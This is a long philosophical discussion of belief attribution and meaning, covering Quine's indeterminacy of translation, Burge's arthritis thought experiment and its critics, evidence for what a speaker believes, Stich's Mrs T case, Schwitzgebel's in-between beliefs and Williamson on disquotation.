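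Quine calls the linguist's translations of words and constructions her analytical hypotheses. He claimed that two complete sets of them could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still give conflicting translations of many sentences. One translation of a sentence might even be true and the other false. Quine thought there was not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about", which is a stronger claim than that we could never be sure which translation was right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* concludes from this that there is never one uniquely correct way to determine either what speakers mean or what they believe.

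According to Quine, the same holds for speakers of our own language. With enough ingenuity, we could stop translating our neighbours word for word and attribute to them views they had never dreamed of, without conflicting with anything they would ever say. He called this an impractical joke. We keep the ordinary translation because it is much easier to use.

A natural reply is that the evidence merely leaves the question open. When two theories in physics fit all the observations we have, we don't usually conclude that there is no fact about which is true. Perhaps "gavagai" means rabbit, and the speakers' behaviour doesn't show it. We might find the answer in the brain of someone who speaks both languages, if a sentence and its correct translation produce the same state there.

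Quine was willing to suppose that such states exist, but he thought they would show only how this person matches up the two languages. Another bilingual could match them up differently and still speak each language in exactly the same way. The reply fails if Quine is right that only dispositions to observable behavior can fix what words mean. Someone who thinks facts about the brain can help fix meaning will say that the two bilinguals understand at least one of the languages differently, and Quine's example gives them no reason to change their mind.

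Dolan (1967), in *A Note on Quine's Theory of Radical Translation*, argues that Quine's theory tacitly assumes a regularity in how bilinguals behave but does not explain it. If the regularity exists, Dolan thinks the best explanation is that people learning a language use evidence that Quine's criteria leave out. Quine would then have underestimated how much evidence there is, though it would not follow that this evidence always picks out a single translation.

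Lewis starts with more evidence than Quine allows, since he includes every physical fact about Karl. He still accepts that some questions may have no single answer. The truth conditions of whole sentences don't settle what each word contributes, so he can agree with Quine about examples like "gavagai". But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could differ about Karl's beliefs and both satisfy all the constraints perfectly. If someone proved they could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He calls this a credo, and it isn't an argument that Quine would have to accept.

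Lewis also allows that sometimes no interpretation satisfies every constraint, and we have to compromise. Alma may be such a case. Suppose she has booked a painter for the eleventh day. To make sense of this, we have to say she believes the builders will stay for ten days. But she talks to people who use "fortnight" for fourteen days and wants to use it as they do, so by Truthfulness her word seems to mean fourteen days. She sincerely says that the builders will be there for a fortnight, so by Manifestation and Triangle she believes they will stay for fourteen days. We can say that her word means ten days, or that she doesn't believe what she says, but either way we have to relax one of the constraints.

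In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) conceded that he had stated his problem too individualistically, as though Karl were the only one of his kind. If we consider the other people who use Alma's word, it is harder to say that it means ten days just because she thinks so. Burge resists reinterpreting speakers like her and would keep the public meaning. His 1978 conclusion about synonyms would let him avoid the conflict.

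## Does the community fix what a speaker's words and beliefs are about?

Alma wants to use "fortnight" as her neighbours do, but she is wrong about how long a fortnight is. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) argued that speakers like her can share their neighbours' concept and still have false beliefs involving it. His example was a medical word that many people only half understand. His conclusion is a form of anti-individualism, the view that what we believe depends on our social or physical surroundings as well as on what goes on inside us.

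### The arthritis patient

Burge's thought experiment has three steps. In the first, a rational man who speaks English well has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He believes correctly that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also comes to think it has spread to his thigh and tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, a fact the man could have found in any dictionary. The patient is surprised, but he gives up his view and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

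In the second step, we imagine that the man has lived exactly the same life up to the moment he speaks to the doctor. He has had the same illnesses and sensations, and he has heard and spoken the same words. In both versions he picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nobody discouraged him from applying it to a thigh. The only difference is how other people use the word. In the imagined community, doctors, dictionary writers and informed laymen apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints as well as to arthritis. So when the man says he has arthritis in his thigh, he uses the word correctly.

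The third step is to conclude that this second man doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or even that he has had arthritis for years. His community's word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, he has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. To report his beliefs, we would need a new word, such as "tharthritis", for the wider family of ailments.

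The two men are the same inside, but the first falsely believes he has arthritis in his thigh, while the second believes he has tharthritis there, and may well be right. Burge concludes that their beliefs differ because their communities do. Nothing after the conversation could explain the difference, since we can suppose each man dies as soon as he has spoken.

We can do the same with Alma by imagining a country just like hers in which "fortnight" means ten days. Her counterpart there says, "A fortnight lasts ten days," and is right, but isn't thinking about fortnights.

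### What follows if Burge is right

Egan, in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, states the conclusion in terms of supervenience. One kind of state supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does. According to Burge, the contents of our beliefs don't supervene on our inner states and behaviour, when these are described without mentioning what our thoughts are about.

This is a stronger claim than that our surroundings affect whether our beliefs are true. In *Other Bodies* (Burge 1982), a man called Alfred correctly believes of an apple that it is wholesome. If we had swapped it for an apple that looked identical but was rotten inside, he would have been wrong. But he would have thought about the second apple in the same way, so Burge says that his belief would have had the same content. The arthritis patient and his counterpart, however, think about their illness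 differently, since only the patient thinks of it as arthritis.

Burge then argues that our physical surroundings can also affect what our beliefs are about, using an example from Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like ours, but the liquid in its rivers and taps, which people there call "water", has a different chemical formula. Adam, who knows no chemistry, hopes there is some water within twenty miles. His duplicate on Twin Earth uses the same words to express a hope about the other liquid. Unlike the arthritis patient, neither has got a definition wrong.

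Our thoughts can still be in our heads in both examples. Meanings are in the head, but what they are depends partly on things outside it, just as a ten-pound note can be in your wallet even though it is a ten-pound note partly because of who printed it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* credits Burge with this correction to Putnam, who had said that meanings aren't in the head.

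MIT's *Burge, 'Individualism and the mental'* asks students to explain Burge's remark that we could also run the thought experiment in reverse. Suppose the man in the imagined community, who uses his word correctly, had lived among us instead. Nothing inside him would be different, but he would be wrong about arthritis. So what he believes depends on his community even when he understands his words.

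Briscoe, in *Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning*, accepts that what your words mean can vary without any physical difference in you, but denies that it can vary without a difference in how you understand them. If he is right, and the two men mean different things by "arthritis", they must also understand the word differently, despite being physically alike.

### Why not say that the patient means something else?

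Nobody has to accept the third step. Sawyer (2003) notes in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* that Burge stressed that his thought experiments are not deductive arguments, and that we could interpret them in ways that suit an individualist, someone who thinks that two people who are the same inside must have the same beliefs.

One such interpretation is that both men use "arthritis" to mean tharthritis. The patient's belief about his thigh may then be true, and his only mistake is thinking that others use the word as he does. His response to the doctor counts against this. If he believed only that he had tharthritis in his thigh, the doctor would not have contradicted him, and he could say that he was right about his leg but had used the wrong word. Instead he gives up his view and lets the doctor settle what "arthritis" applies to. Philosophers call this deference, and it suggests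 that he meant to talk about the same disease as everyone else.

But deference doesn't rule out the individualist's interpretation. Someone who had always used "yawl" to mean "ketch" would also stop calling ketches yawls when a sailor corrected him, and he might not explain that he had been right about the boats. The patient's next question is better evidence against that interpretation. If he had meant tharthritis, we would expect him to still think that the trouble in his wrists had spread to his thigh, and to ask what it was called. Instead he asks what is wrong with his thigh, as though he had lost his explanation of the pain. Even this isn't conclusive, since the doctor's answer may also have made him doubt that his pains have a common cause.

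Another interpretation is that the patient is wrong only about a word. Both men believe that people around them would call the ailment in the thigh "arthritis", which is true in one community and false in the other. Their beliefs would then differ no more than Alfred's beliefs about the two apples. The patient surely has this belief about the word. But his remark to the doctor, like Alma's remark about the builders, is about more than a word, since he fears that a disease has spread to his leg.

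Both interpretations also force us to reinterpret much else that people say. If "arthritis" means tharthritis when the patient talks about his thigh, it presumably meant the same when he talked about his wrists. His family would have to withdraw years of reports that he believed he had arthritis, and hardly anyone would do this after hearing one odd remark. According to Sawyer, reinterpretation also makes psychological generalisations less general. For example, we might say that people who believe they have arthritis in a knee tend to avoid stairs. If people who understand the word slightly differently have different concepts, this no longer describes a belief that they share.

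Burge does accept a limit to face-value reports. His example is someone who is generally competent and reasonable but thinks "orangutan" is the word for a fruit drink. It would be misleading to report that this person believes he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast.

It is hard to say how badly someone must misuse a word before we reach this limit. Sawyer suggests that people who can tell some Fs from other things, but not all of them, usually have a partial grasp of the concept. For example, someone might call both sofas and overstuffed armchairs "sofas". The arthritis patient passes this test easily, because he is right about his wrists, fingers and ankles. The person who thinks that an orangutan is a drink fails it. Alma seems to fail it too, since she would apply "fortnight" to every ten-day period and to no period that she knew lasted fourteen days. She would let her neighbour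 correct her, but the case for reporting her at face value relies on this deference much more than the case for the patient does.

### What should the doctor make of the remark?

The patient is generally sensible but has said something that any dictionary contradicts, so by Quine's maxim the doctor should suspect a hidden difference of language. Truth-maximising charity seems to support the same conclusion. If "arthritis" means tharthritis when he says it, his remark about the thigh may be true, and most of his other remarks are still true. He has had tharthritis for years, there are various kinds of it, and it is better to have it than cancer of the liver.

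Grandy's principle of humanity supports the opposite conclusion. The patient learned the word from casual talk, and nobody had told him that only joints can have arthritis. Many of us would have made the same mistake in his position, so we can interpret his words in the usual way and say that he is wrong.

Burge can accept much of Quine's advice. The doctor is right to suspect a difference of language, if that means the patient would explain the word differently than she would. But this doesn't settle whether his belief has a different content. Buckley's distinction between a concept and a speaker's entry for it lets us say that the patient has the doctor's concept but a mistaken entry for it.

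### Whose usage counts?

Davidson thought that what a speaker means depends on how we could best interpret that speaker's own words and behaviour. Jackman reports in *Individualism and Interpretation* that Davidson criticised Burge for claiming that social usage can determine what we think and say. On Davidson's approach, it seems wrong to give the patient's word a meaning he doesn't know just because his doctor knows it.

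Even if other people help to fix what the patient believes, he doesn't have to consult them to find out what he believes. When he says, "I believe that I have arthritis in my thigh," he uses "arthritis" with the same meaning as when he says, "I have arthritis in my thigh." Whatever his community contributes to the content of the belief, it also contributes to his statement about the belief, so the two match. He can therefore know what he believes without being able to define all the words he uses to say it. This self-knowledge seems modest, but it is the kind most of us have when we talk about inflation or viruses.

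In *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism*, Jackman (1996) argues that self-knowledge causes more trouble for individualists than for Burge. He defends the "expressive constraint" that speakers have beliefs with the same content as their sincere utterances. Some philosophers might say that the patient's words have their public meaning but his beliefs have a private content. He could then sincerely say something without believing it, and Jackman points out that there would be nothing wrong with sincerely saying, "Carburetors are expensive, but I don't believe it."

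Jackman tries to reconcile Burge with Davidson by distinguishing two kinds of individualism. Ascriptional individualism restricts the beliefs we can attribute to someone, so that we can't interpret the patient by the community's usage. Methodological individualism requires only that whatever contributes to the content of a person's thoughts be grounded in their own attitudes. Jackman accepts the second and rejects the first. Speakers think of their language as a shared practice that they can be wrong about, so when we interpret the patient by the community's usage, we are following his own view of how his words work. Jackman thinks this is also the best way to understand slips, malapropisms and serious misunderstandings.

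This helps explain why deference matters. It also implies that someone who didn't treat a word as part of a shared practice might not share the public concept. If the patient had told his doctor that he would go on using "arthritis" for thigh pains whatever the medical profession thought, we would have a much better reason to say he had his own concept.

But deference may not distinguish the patient from his counterpart. *Mental Content Externalism and Social Understanding* argues, from widespread assumptions about dispositions and meaning, that Burge must count people as expressing the same concept if they would defer to the same understanding. The patient and his counterpart are the same inside, so presumably both would believe a doctor who said that only joints can have arthritis, and both would believe a doctor who said that thighs can have it too. If these dispositions fix their concepts,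 they share a concept. Burge could answer that the patient defers only to the people whose word he has picked up, not to anyone who sounds like a doctor. These are different people in the two cases, and which people they are doesn't depend on what is inside him.

Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, calls deference a red herring and gives the community a more basic role than Jackman does. He thinks people's beliefs depend partly on their dispositions to use sentences that already have meaning in their public language. On this view, the patient's readiness to assert "I have arthritis in my thigh" contributes directly to his having that belief.

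### Social content and psychological content

Other critics grant that we report the patient's belief with the public meaning of "arthritis", but doubt that psychologists should use this content to explain what he does. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of the mind seems to support this doubt. He argues in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980) that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of mental representations, not to what the representations are about. Similarly, a computer program can alphabetize names without any information about the people who have them. The same processes would then occur in the patient and his counterpart, so it seems that a psychologist could ignore the difference between their communities.

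In *Other Bodies*, Burge attributes to Fodor the view that the thoughts of people like Adam and his duplicate have the same content and differ only in what they apply it to, like Alfred's thoughts about the two apples. Burge replies that this would be plausible if "water" were like "this" or "I", which can refer to different things each time we use them. But in English "water" always applies to the same kind of liquid. We can make it apply to something else only by changing its meaning, which we could do with any word.

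Brian Loar distinguished a belief's social content from its psychological content. The social content is what we state after "believes that", and it can depend on how the community uses words. The psychological content is how the believer conceives of things, which depends only on the individual.

Belief reports don't always match psychological contents. When Loar's version of Pierre says in both French and English that London is pretty, a single report covers two beliefs with different psychological contents. The patient and his counterpart have beliefs with the same psychological content, but we need different reports to describe them. Both men worry about their thighs, make an appointment and say the same words to the doctor. Seymour (1992), in *Les experiences de Burge et les contenus de pensee*, follows Loar and holds that the arthritis example bears only on how we attribute beliefs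 and other attitudes, not on the contents that cognitive psychology studies.

Burge thinks this gives too little importance to ordinary reports. In *Other Bodies* he says that we explain what people do, and judge how rational they are, using the words that follow "believes that". For many purposes he is right. If the patient reads a leaflet about arthritis and learns something about the disease in his wrists, it is hard to describe what he has learned without using the public concept. But if we want to predict whether he will put arthritis cream on his thigh, it helps more to know how he conceives of the disease. We can't learn that from his sincere statement that he has arthritis, even if the statement is good evidence of the social content of his belief.

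The linguist Noam Chomsky rejects the intuition that Burge starts from. According to *Mind Language and the Limits of Inquiry*, he thinks what our words refer to depends on our rich and varied conceptions of things, and he resists treating reference as social. Someone who shares his reaction won't be persuaded by the third step of the argument, but they still have to explain why ordinary reports so often ignore differences in how people conceive of things.

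### Could the patient be making a medical mistake?

Åsa Wikforss offered individualists another reply in 2001. According to Sawyer, Wikforss thought the existing replies left individualists with a bad choice. They could give up the idea that the contents they cared about determine what our words refer to, or they could say that nearly everyone has different concepts. She proposed that both men have the ordinary concept of arthritis.

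She argues that the patient's mistake may be about medicine, not about the word. Doctors currently say that arthritis affects only joints. If later research showed that it can also affect ligaments, they would revise their account and keep using the word for the same disease. The imagined community could be our own after that revision. The two communities would then have different theories of one disease, and we would have no reason to say that the two men have different concepts.

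Sawyer replies that Wikforss has described what people in the story might not know, but that Burge is entitled to say what is true in it. Burge stipulates that our word "arthritis" applies correctly only to ailments of the joints, and that the other community's word applies to more. If the other community merely had a different theory of arthritis, this would be a different thought experiment.

This answers the objection for this example, but Wikforss's point is still useful in other cases. When we hear someone say something odd about a disease, we usually can't stipulate whether they have misunderstood a word or hold an unusual theory. Alma's case is clearer because no discovery about fortnights could show that they last ten days.

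Sawyer also points out that Burge doesn't need a speaker who misunderstands a word. In a 1986 paper, Burge described a man who recognises sofas as well as anyone and knows that people take them to be furniture. The man begins to suspect that they are really works of art or religious objects, and he proposes reasonable ways to find out. Burge then imagines a community where the things that look like sofas really are such objects, and would collapse if someone sat on them. A man there who is the same inside develops the same doubts, and he is right. Since there are no sofas in this community, Burge concludes that the second man isn't thinking about sofas.

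The first man resembles Williamson's Peter, who rejects "Every vixen is a vixen" because of his theory about foxes. The first man has not misunderstood "sofa", so we can't explain his strange statements by saying he speaks a different language. His example also shows that Burge thinks the community can be wrong. Competent speakers may agree that sofas are upholstered seats for two or more people, and their agreement settles what the word means. But they arrived at this account by thinking about actual sofas, and they could be mistaken about what sofas are.

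### Do Burge's two papers fit together?

In his 1978 paper, Burge seems to give weight to the speaker's own understanding. Watson isn't sure what "sibling" means, and Burge doubts that Watson believes Holmes has an older male sibling. In the 1979 paper, the patient doesn't fully understand "arthritis", but Burge says he still has beliefs about arthritis. Burge can appear to have changed his mind about whether understanding matters.

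The two conclusions are compatible, because in both cases Burge stays close to what the speaker accepts. Watson doesn't accept the "sibling" sentence, so Burge hesitates to report that belief. The patient accepts "I have arthritis in my thigh", so Burge reports that he believes it. Burge in effect applies disquotation to people whom Kripke would exclude.

The second paper's argument also needs something like the first paper's conclusion. If "arthritis" means the same as "inflammation of the joints", and we could always exchange synonyms after "believes that", the patient would believe that he has an inflammation of the joints in his thigh, which is as absurd as believing that fourteen days last ten. Sawyer notes that Burge had already argued in 1978 that someone can coherently doubt that two expressions are synonymous, and that he was aware of this possibility when he wrote the later paper.

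There is still some tension between Burge's two papers. If the public meaning of a word fixes what the patient believes, two expressions with the same public meaning seem to give us the same belief, and Church could use this to turn the second paper against the first. Burge's later work on sofas provides an answer. Even the most competent speakers, who use "sofa" and its definition interchangeably, can be wrong about what sofas are. The word and the definition can therefore express different concepts, and the difference doesn't depend on anyone's private understanding.

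This answer works well for "arthritis", since doctors could learn more about the disease and revise their definition, but not for "fortnight", where no such discovery is possible. To report Alma at face value without attributing the absurd belief to her, we still have to rely on the 1978 argument about synonyms, which Watson's hesitation over "sibling" did not strongly support.

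## What evidence beyond assent shows what someone believes?

When Alma says that a fortnight lasts ten days, she may have misunderstood the word or added seven and seven incorrectly. She accepts the sentence either way, so her neighbour can't tell from her assent which mistake she has made. He has to look at what else she says and does.

### Six kinds of evidence

He could start by asking her what "fortnight" means. The answer "two weeks" would suggest that she has miscounted, while "ten days" would suggest that she has misunderstood the word. But people often can't define words they use well, so a poor definition is only weak evidence of a poor grasp of the word. The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book on everyday psychology, warns that we are bad at stating the principles behind our own classifications. Most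 of us can point out the couches in a furniture shop, but few of us could give a rule that covers every couch and nothing else.

Stich puts more trust in how people classify particular things. The neighbour could show Alma a calendar with a row for each week and ask her to mark a fortnight. If she has only miscounted, she will probably mark two rows. This test works less well when people can't tell by looking whether something belongs to a category. Stich notes that we would learn much less about someone's concept of a diamond by asking which gemlike stones are diamonds, because a person who picks out a piece of glass may just be unable to tell it from a diamond.

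The way someone classifies objects can also fail to show that they treat two words differently. Williamson, in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, describes Pat, who learned "furze" and "gorse" on separate occasions, recognises the shrub equally well under either name, and would apply both words to the same bushes. Because she has met lookalike species before, she is slightly less confident that furze is gorse than that furze is furze, but we would discover this only by asking her.

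The neighbour could also see what Alma infers. Suppose a room costs £10 a day or £70 a week. Asked the price for a fortnight, someone who thinks a fortnight is two weeks will probably double the weekly price and say £140, while someone who thinks it is ten days will say £100. Inferences are good evidence of what a person expects, but not of why she expects it. *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* gives the example of someone who believes that arthritis begins with an inflammation of the trachea, and so tells a friend with a sore throat to see a doctor. He would give the same advice whether he had misunderstood the word "arthritis" or picked up a false medical theory.

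Conduct is evidence of belief even when there are no words. Williamson says we explain why a cat jumped into a full bathtub by assuming that she believed it was empty. If Alma borrows money for a fortnight, the neighbour can see when she pays it back. But what people do also depends on what they want and can afford, and a belief doesn't always affect behaviour when we would expect it to. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence* (2025) argues that psychological theories have not explained when a particular belief influences what someone does.

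The neighbour can also look for an explanation of the apparent mistake, for instance by asking Alma where she got ten days. She might say that she added seven and seven wrongly, or that she once stayed at a hotel whose "fortnight" was ten nights. Or she might say that she was counting working days, in which case she hasn't made a mistake, because a fortnight normally contains ten of those. Asking where the idea came from is often the most useful question, because the answer can reveal a possibility the hearer hadn't considered. But people can be wrong about where their ideas came from, and may invent a reason on the spot.

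Finally, he can correct her and see how she reacts. If she counts on her fingers and laughs, she has probably miscounted. If she says, "Really? I thought it was ten," she has probably misunderstood the word. But because he has already told her the answer, her reaction also depends on how much she trusts him and whether she minds being wrong.

### A calculation with invented numbers

No single piece of this evidence is conclusive, but we can combine several. Consider two hypotheses about Alma:

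- **W:** she thinks that "fortnight" means ten days.
- **F:** she knows that it means two weeks but has miscounted the days.

Few adults get seven plus seven wrong, so suppose the neighbour starts by giving W a probability of 0.8 and F 0.2. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented. For each new piece of evidence, he estimates how likely it would be if each hypothesis were true. He multiplies each hypothesis's probability by that likelihood, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

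| What Alma does | Likelihood on W | Likelihood on F | New probability of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a fortnight is two weeks | 0.05 | 0.9 | about 0.82 |
| Returns a fortnight's loan on day 14 | 0.1 | 0.6 | about 0.96 |

For the first row, 0.2 × 0.9 is 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.05 is 0.04, so the new probability of F is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04). The second row uses that result as its prior. Each update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods. Alma's definition is 18 times as likely under F as under W, and the date of her repayment is 6 times as likely. Together they change the odds from 4 to 1 against F to 27 to 1 in favour.

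The calculation assumes that the repayment is separate evidence. If the lender reminded Alma on day 14 that the money was due, she would probably have paid that day under either hypothesis, so the neighbour should leave F at about 0.82.

It also compares only the hypotheses he has thought of. If Alma was counting working days, she would also call a fortnight two weeks and repay the loan on day 14. This evidence would still count just as strongly against W, but it doesn't show that she miscounted. He has to ask her about the ten days to find out whether she did.

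### Two descriptions of one mistake

If Alma had given any answer other than "two weeks", the probability of W would have risen from 0.8 to about 0.97, because the probability of such an answer is 0.95 if W is true and 0.1 if F is true. If she had also marked ten days on the calendar, asked for £100 and repaid the loan on day ten, the neighbour could have been almost certain that she had misunderstood the word.

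The neighbour can still describe what she believes in two ways. She has a false belief about fortnights on the public account, or a true belief about what she calls a fortnight on the idiolect account. Each of her answers is equally likely on both accounts, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his odds don't change. Asking her about more calendars and loans won't help him decide between the accounts.

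An example in Heck's *Solving Frege's Puzzle* (2012) shows a similar gap. Fred reads that the writer Mark Twain has died and isn't much affected. Later his grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a neighbour he was very fond of, has died, and he is distraught. Fred doesn't know that Twain was Clemens. His change of mood is good evidence that he has acquired a new belief, but Heck argues that it doesn't follow, without further argument, that the new belief has a different content from the old one. Behaviour and feelings can therefore show that someone has two beliefs without showing whether the beliefs have the same content.

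Alma's reaction to correction seems more promising, because it shows whether she lets other people settle what her word applies to. If she says she was wrong about how long a fortnight is, we can take her literally on the public account but not on the idiolect account.

Refusing the correction would have been strong evidence against the public account, so accepting it must be some evidence in its favour. That evidence is weak, because almost anyone would accept correction about a word that is in every dictionary, whatever they had meant by it before.

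A speaker's reaction to an expert also depends on what the expert says. In the version of Burge's arthritis story in *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood*, the patient accepts an expert's correction. In the other community, an expert tells the patient's counterpart that he is using the word properly. Their reactions differ because the experts told them different things, so they don't reveal any earlier difference inside the two speakers.

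So Alma's reaction alone doesn't show which description is correct. It supports the public account only for someone who accepts that deference helps determine what a person believes. The neighbour and a defender of the idiolect account could agree about everything Alma will ever say and do, and still disagree about whether deference has that role.

### Mrs T and McKinley

Both descriptions assume that Alma has a definite belief and that we only need the right words for it. Stich questions this assumption with the example of Mrs T, who had worked for his family. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had deeply shocked her, and she often talked about it in her sixties. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. In Stich's slightly idealised account, a few weeks before her death she still said, when asked, that McKinley was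 assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was.

Mrs T still sincerely assented to "McKinley was assassinated", and she had once understood every word of it. But she had lost almost everything else she knew about presidents, murder and death, and nearly everyone Stich asked said that she no longer believed McKinley was assassinated.

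Stich uses the case to argue against the theory that a belief is something like a sentence stored in the head, and that which belief it is depends on how it would interact with other mental states. If Mrs T's other memories came back, her stored sentence would interact with them as it did before, and would again lead her to conclude that McKinley was dead. The theory therefore implies that she still has her old belief, but most people think she doesn't.

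It is also hard to say when she stopped believing this, because she lost her memories one at a time and no particular loss seems to mark the end of the belief. Children learning science pose the same problem in reverse. When Stich's eight-year-old son said that E = mc², his belief seemed very different from a physicist's, but there is no obvious point in his education at which it would become the same.

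In *A Content Theory of Belief*, the next chapter of the book, Stich concludes that belief reports are judgements of similarity. Roughly, when we say that someone believes that p, we are saying that she is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead us to say "p" sincerely. Two people's states can be similar in three main ways:

- They interact in similar ways with perception, inference and action.
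- They belong to similar networks of other beliefs.
- The words the two people would use to express them refer to the same things.

Which evidence matters most depends on why we are asking. Stich imagines two quiz show producers choosing a question that little Alice won't be able to answer. One suggests asking what E equals in Einstein's equation, and the other objects that she knows that E = mc². The objection sounds right because the producers care only about what she will say. If they needed her to solve a physics problem, they would deny that she believed it.

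Stich imagines a similar situation for Mrs T. She sees her husband apparently receiving electric shocks. Someone tells her that a red button will stop the shocks if McKinley was assassinated, and a green one will if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. Stich finds it almost impossible to deny that she does this because she believes McKinley was assassinated.

The test shows less than he suggests. Mrs T could pass it by matching words, since the instruction contains the sentence she remembers. If the sentence had been "McKinley was blicked" and she had accepted it without knowing what "blicked" meant, she could have chosen the red button in the same way. The test does show that she still accepts the sentence and can reason with it. To find out whether she believes anything about a killing, we would have to give her a task that doesn't name the crime, such as deciding whether to send McKinley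 a birthday card.

Stich argues that context can make a judgement of similarity as precise as we like. This is his answer to the objection that similarity is too vague for belief reports, since changing a single word can make a report false. A gallery visitor may call two portraits by different painters very similar, and she would still do so if one sitter had no earrings. An expert who calls a Rembrandt and a forgery very similar would not do so if the earrings were missing from one of them.

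If Stich is right, the neighbour's question about Alma may have no answer until he has a purpose in asking it. If he wants to know when she expects the builders to leave, the network of her beliefs matters most, and he should say that she believes they will stay for ten days. He can report her in her own words if he instead wants to know which claim she would dispute in a conversation about fortnights. Stich later summarised his view in *Reply to Egan*, saying that such reports are vague, sensitive to context and relative to the observer.

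Stich's theory depends heavily on what people find it natural to say. He concludes that the everyday concept of belief is broad, meaning that it takes account of things outside the believer's head. Hewson disputes this. She found empirical evidence that ordinary judgements favoured a narrow concept. Her finding doesn't show that anyone would credit Mrs T with the belief, but it is a reason for caution about building a theory on the reactions of the people Stich happened to ask.

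### When conduct does not match sincere words

Mrs T still said the right words after losing the beliefs that had given them meaning. Schwitzgebel's examples in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* are people who fully understand what they say and have good reasons for saying it, but don't live accordingly.

Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when one of them says something insightful than when other students do. Kaipeng has accepted the Stoic arguments that death is not bad, but he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he fears pain. Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but he drives to the bridge on each of the next two days.

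Schwitzgebel explains why he calls Juliet's state of belief in-between by comparing her to a computer that almost never crashes except after a print job. We can tell a child who wants to play games on it that the computer is stable, and tell a friend who needs to print her dissertation that it isn't, but an accurate description has to say when it crashes. Similarly, we can say that Juliet believes in equality if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, and deny it if a black student asks whether to take her course.

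He considers four other answers:

- **She believes what she says.** Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler reserve the word "belief" for attitudes that respond to evidence and argument. Gendler calls Juliet's automatic reactions "aliefs". Schwitzgebel replies that habits respond to evidence too. If you start parking somewhere new, you soon begin walking there without thinking. Considered opinions, on the other hand, are often stubborn.
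- **She believes what her conduct suggests.** David Hunter thinks that people can have beliefs that they themselves reject as false. Schwitzgebel feels the pull of this answer, but says that it leaves out everything Juliet would argue for and endorse.
- **Her belief changes with the situation.** Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race at all.
- **She believes both things.** Schwitzgebel says that this is confusing until we add the respects in which she acts like a believer in equality and those in which she doesn't, and that once we have added them, we don't need the contradiction.

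In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift*, Rowbottom defends the third answer against these criticisms and proposes two mechanisms by which people's confidence could change with context. This seems to fit Ben well, since he knows about the bridge when he reads the email but has forgotten it by the time he is driving. It fits Juliet less well, because she can undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality even while agreeing with its conclusion.

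Juliet's case differs from Pierre's, though the fourth answer may remind readers of Salmon's view of Pierre. Pierre would give up one of his contradictory beliefs as soon as he learned that Londres is London, whereas Juliet may know all about her own reactions and still be unable to stop having them.

Schwitzgebel admits that his case for counting conduct is partly practical. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues that we should use the word "belief" to describe how people act in and react to the world in general, because that is what we should care about most and because doing so encourages us to examine ourselves. Someone who thinks there is already a fact about what Juliet believes won't accept this as evidence about it. But they still need to say which of her dispositions make up the belief, and they can't settle that from her sincere words alone.

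Juliet's conduct casts doubt on whether she fully believes what she says, not on what her words mean. Conduct is therefore good evidence against a professed belief, but it doesn't help much with a misunderstanding like Alma's until we also know what she would say.

### Mistakes in our own reports

Williamson points out that the neighbour may also make mistakes when he turns his evidence about Alma into a report. Williamson regards Kripke's disquotation principles as heuristics, or rules of thumb, which are quick and usually right, but not always. He compares them with the way we use boundaries between colours to see the shapes of things, which can fail when something is camouflaged.

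He suggests that the basic rule is just that people assent to "p" if and only if they believe that p. Kripke's conditions about normality, sincerity, reflection and reticence cover cases where we already know the rule fails, but there may be others. A normal speaker who is thinking carefully can still misunderstand a sentence with several negatives and sincerely agree to the opposite of what she believes.

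Williamson describes another rule, "Just Ask," in which you find out whether someone believes something by asking them, "Do you believe it?" This can give a different result from the first rule. For example, an honest agnostic will answer "No" to "Do you believe that there is a god?" but "I don't know" to "Is there a god?"

Both rules go wrong when they give different results for sentences that say the same thing. In Williamson's example, Penny learns the word "furze" from bushes with yellow flowers and "gorse" from the same kind of bush when it is brown and bare. She accepts "Furze has yellow flowers" but not "Gorse has yellow flowers". Williamson argues that "Penny believes that furze has yellow flowers" and "Penny believes that gorse has yellow flowers" must both be true or both be false, because the two reports have the same structure and their matching words have the same meanings. If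 he is right, we, rather than Penny, make a mistake when we accept the first report and reject the second, as we may be tempted to do.

Williamson thinks we deny the "gorse" report because we have applied the rule about assent, which directly classifies reports as true or false. He considers the reply that we avoid the report only because it would mislead people, but this doesn't explain why we also deny it. "The Professor is sober this morning" may wrongly suggest that he is often drunk, but that doesn't entitle us to say that he isn't sober.

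Salmon (1995), in *Being of Two Minds*, adds a third language to Pierre's story to show how badly the rules can fail. Pierre also learns Italian, and takes "Londra" to be a third city, about which he has no opinion. Asked whether London is pretty, he says yes in French, no in English and "I don't know" in Italian. He already believes that London is pretty, so even a sincere "I don't know" doesn't prove that someone lacks a belief. Salmon therefore rejects the natural definition of suspending judgement as neither believing something nor believing its opposite, because it implies that Pierre can't suspend judgement about whether London is pretty.

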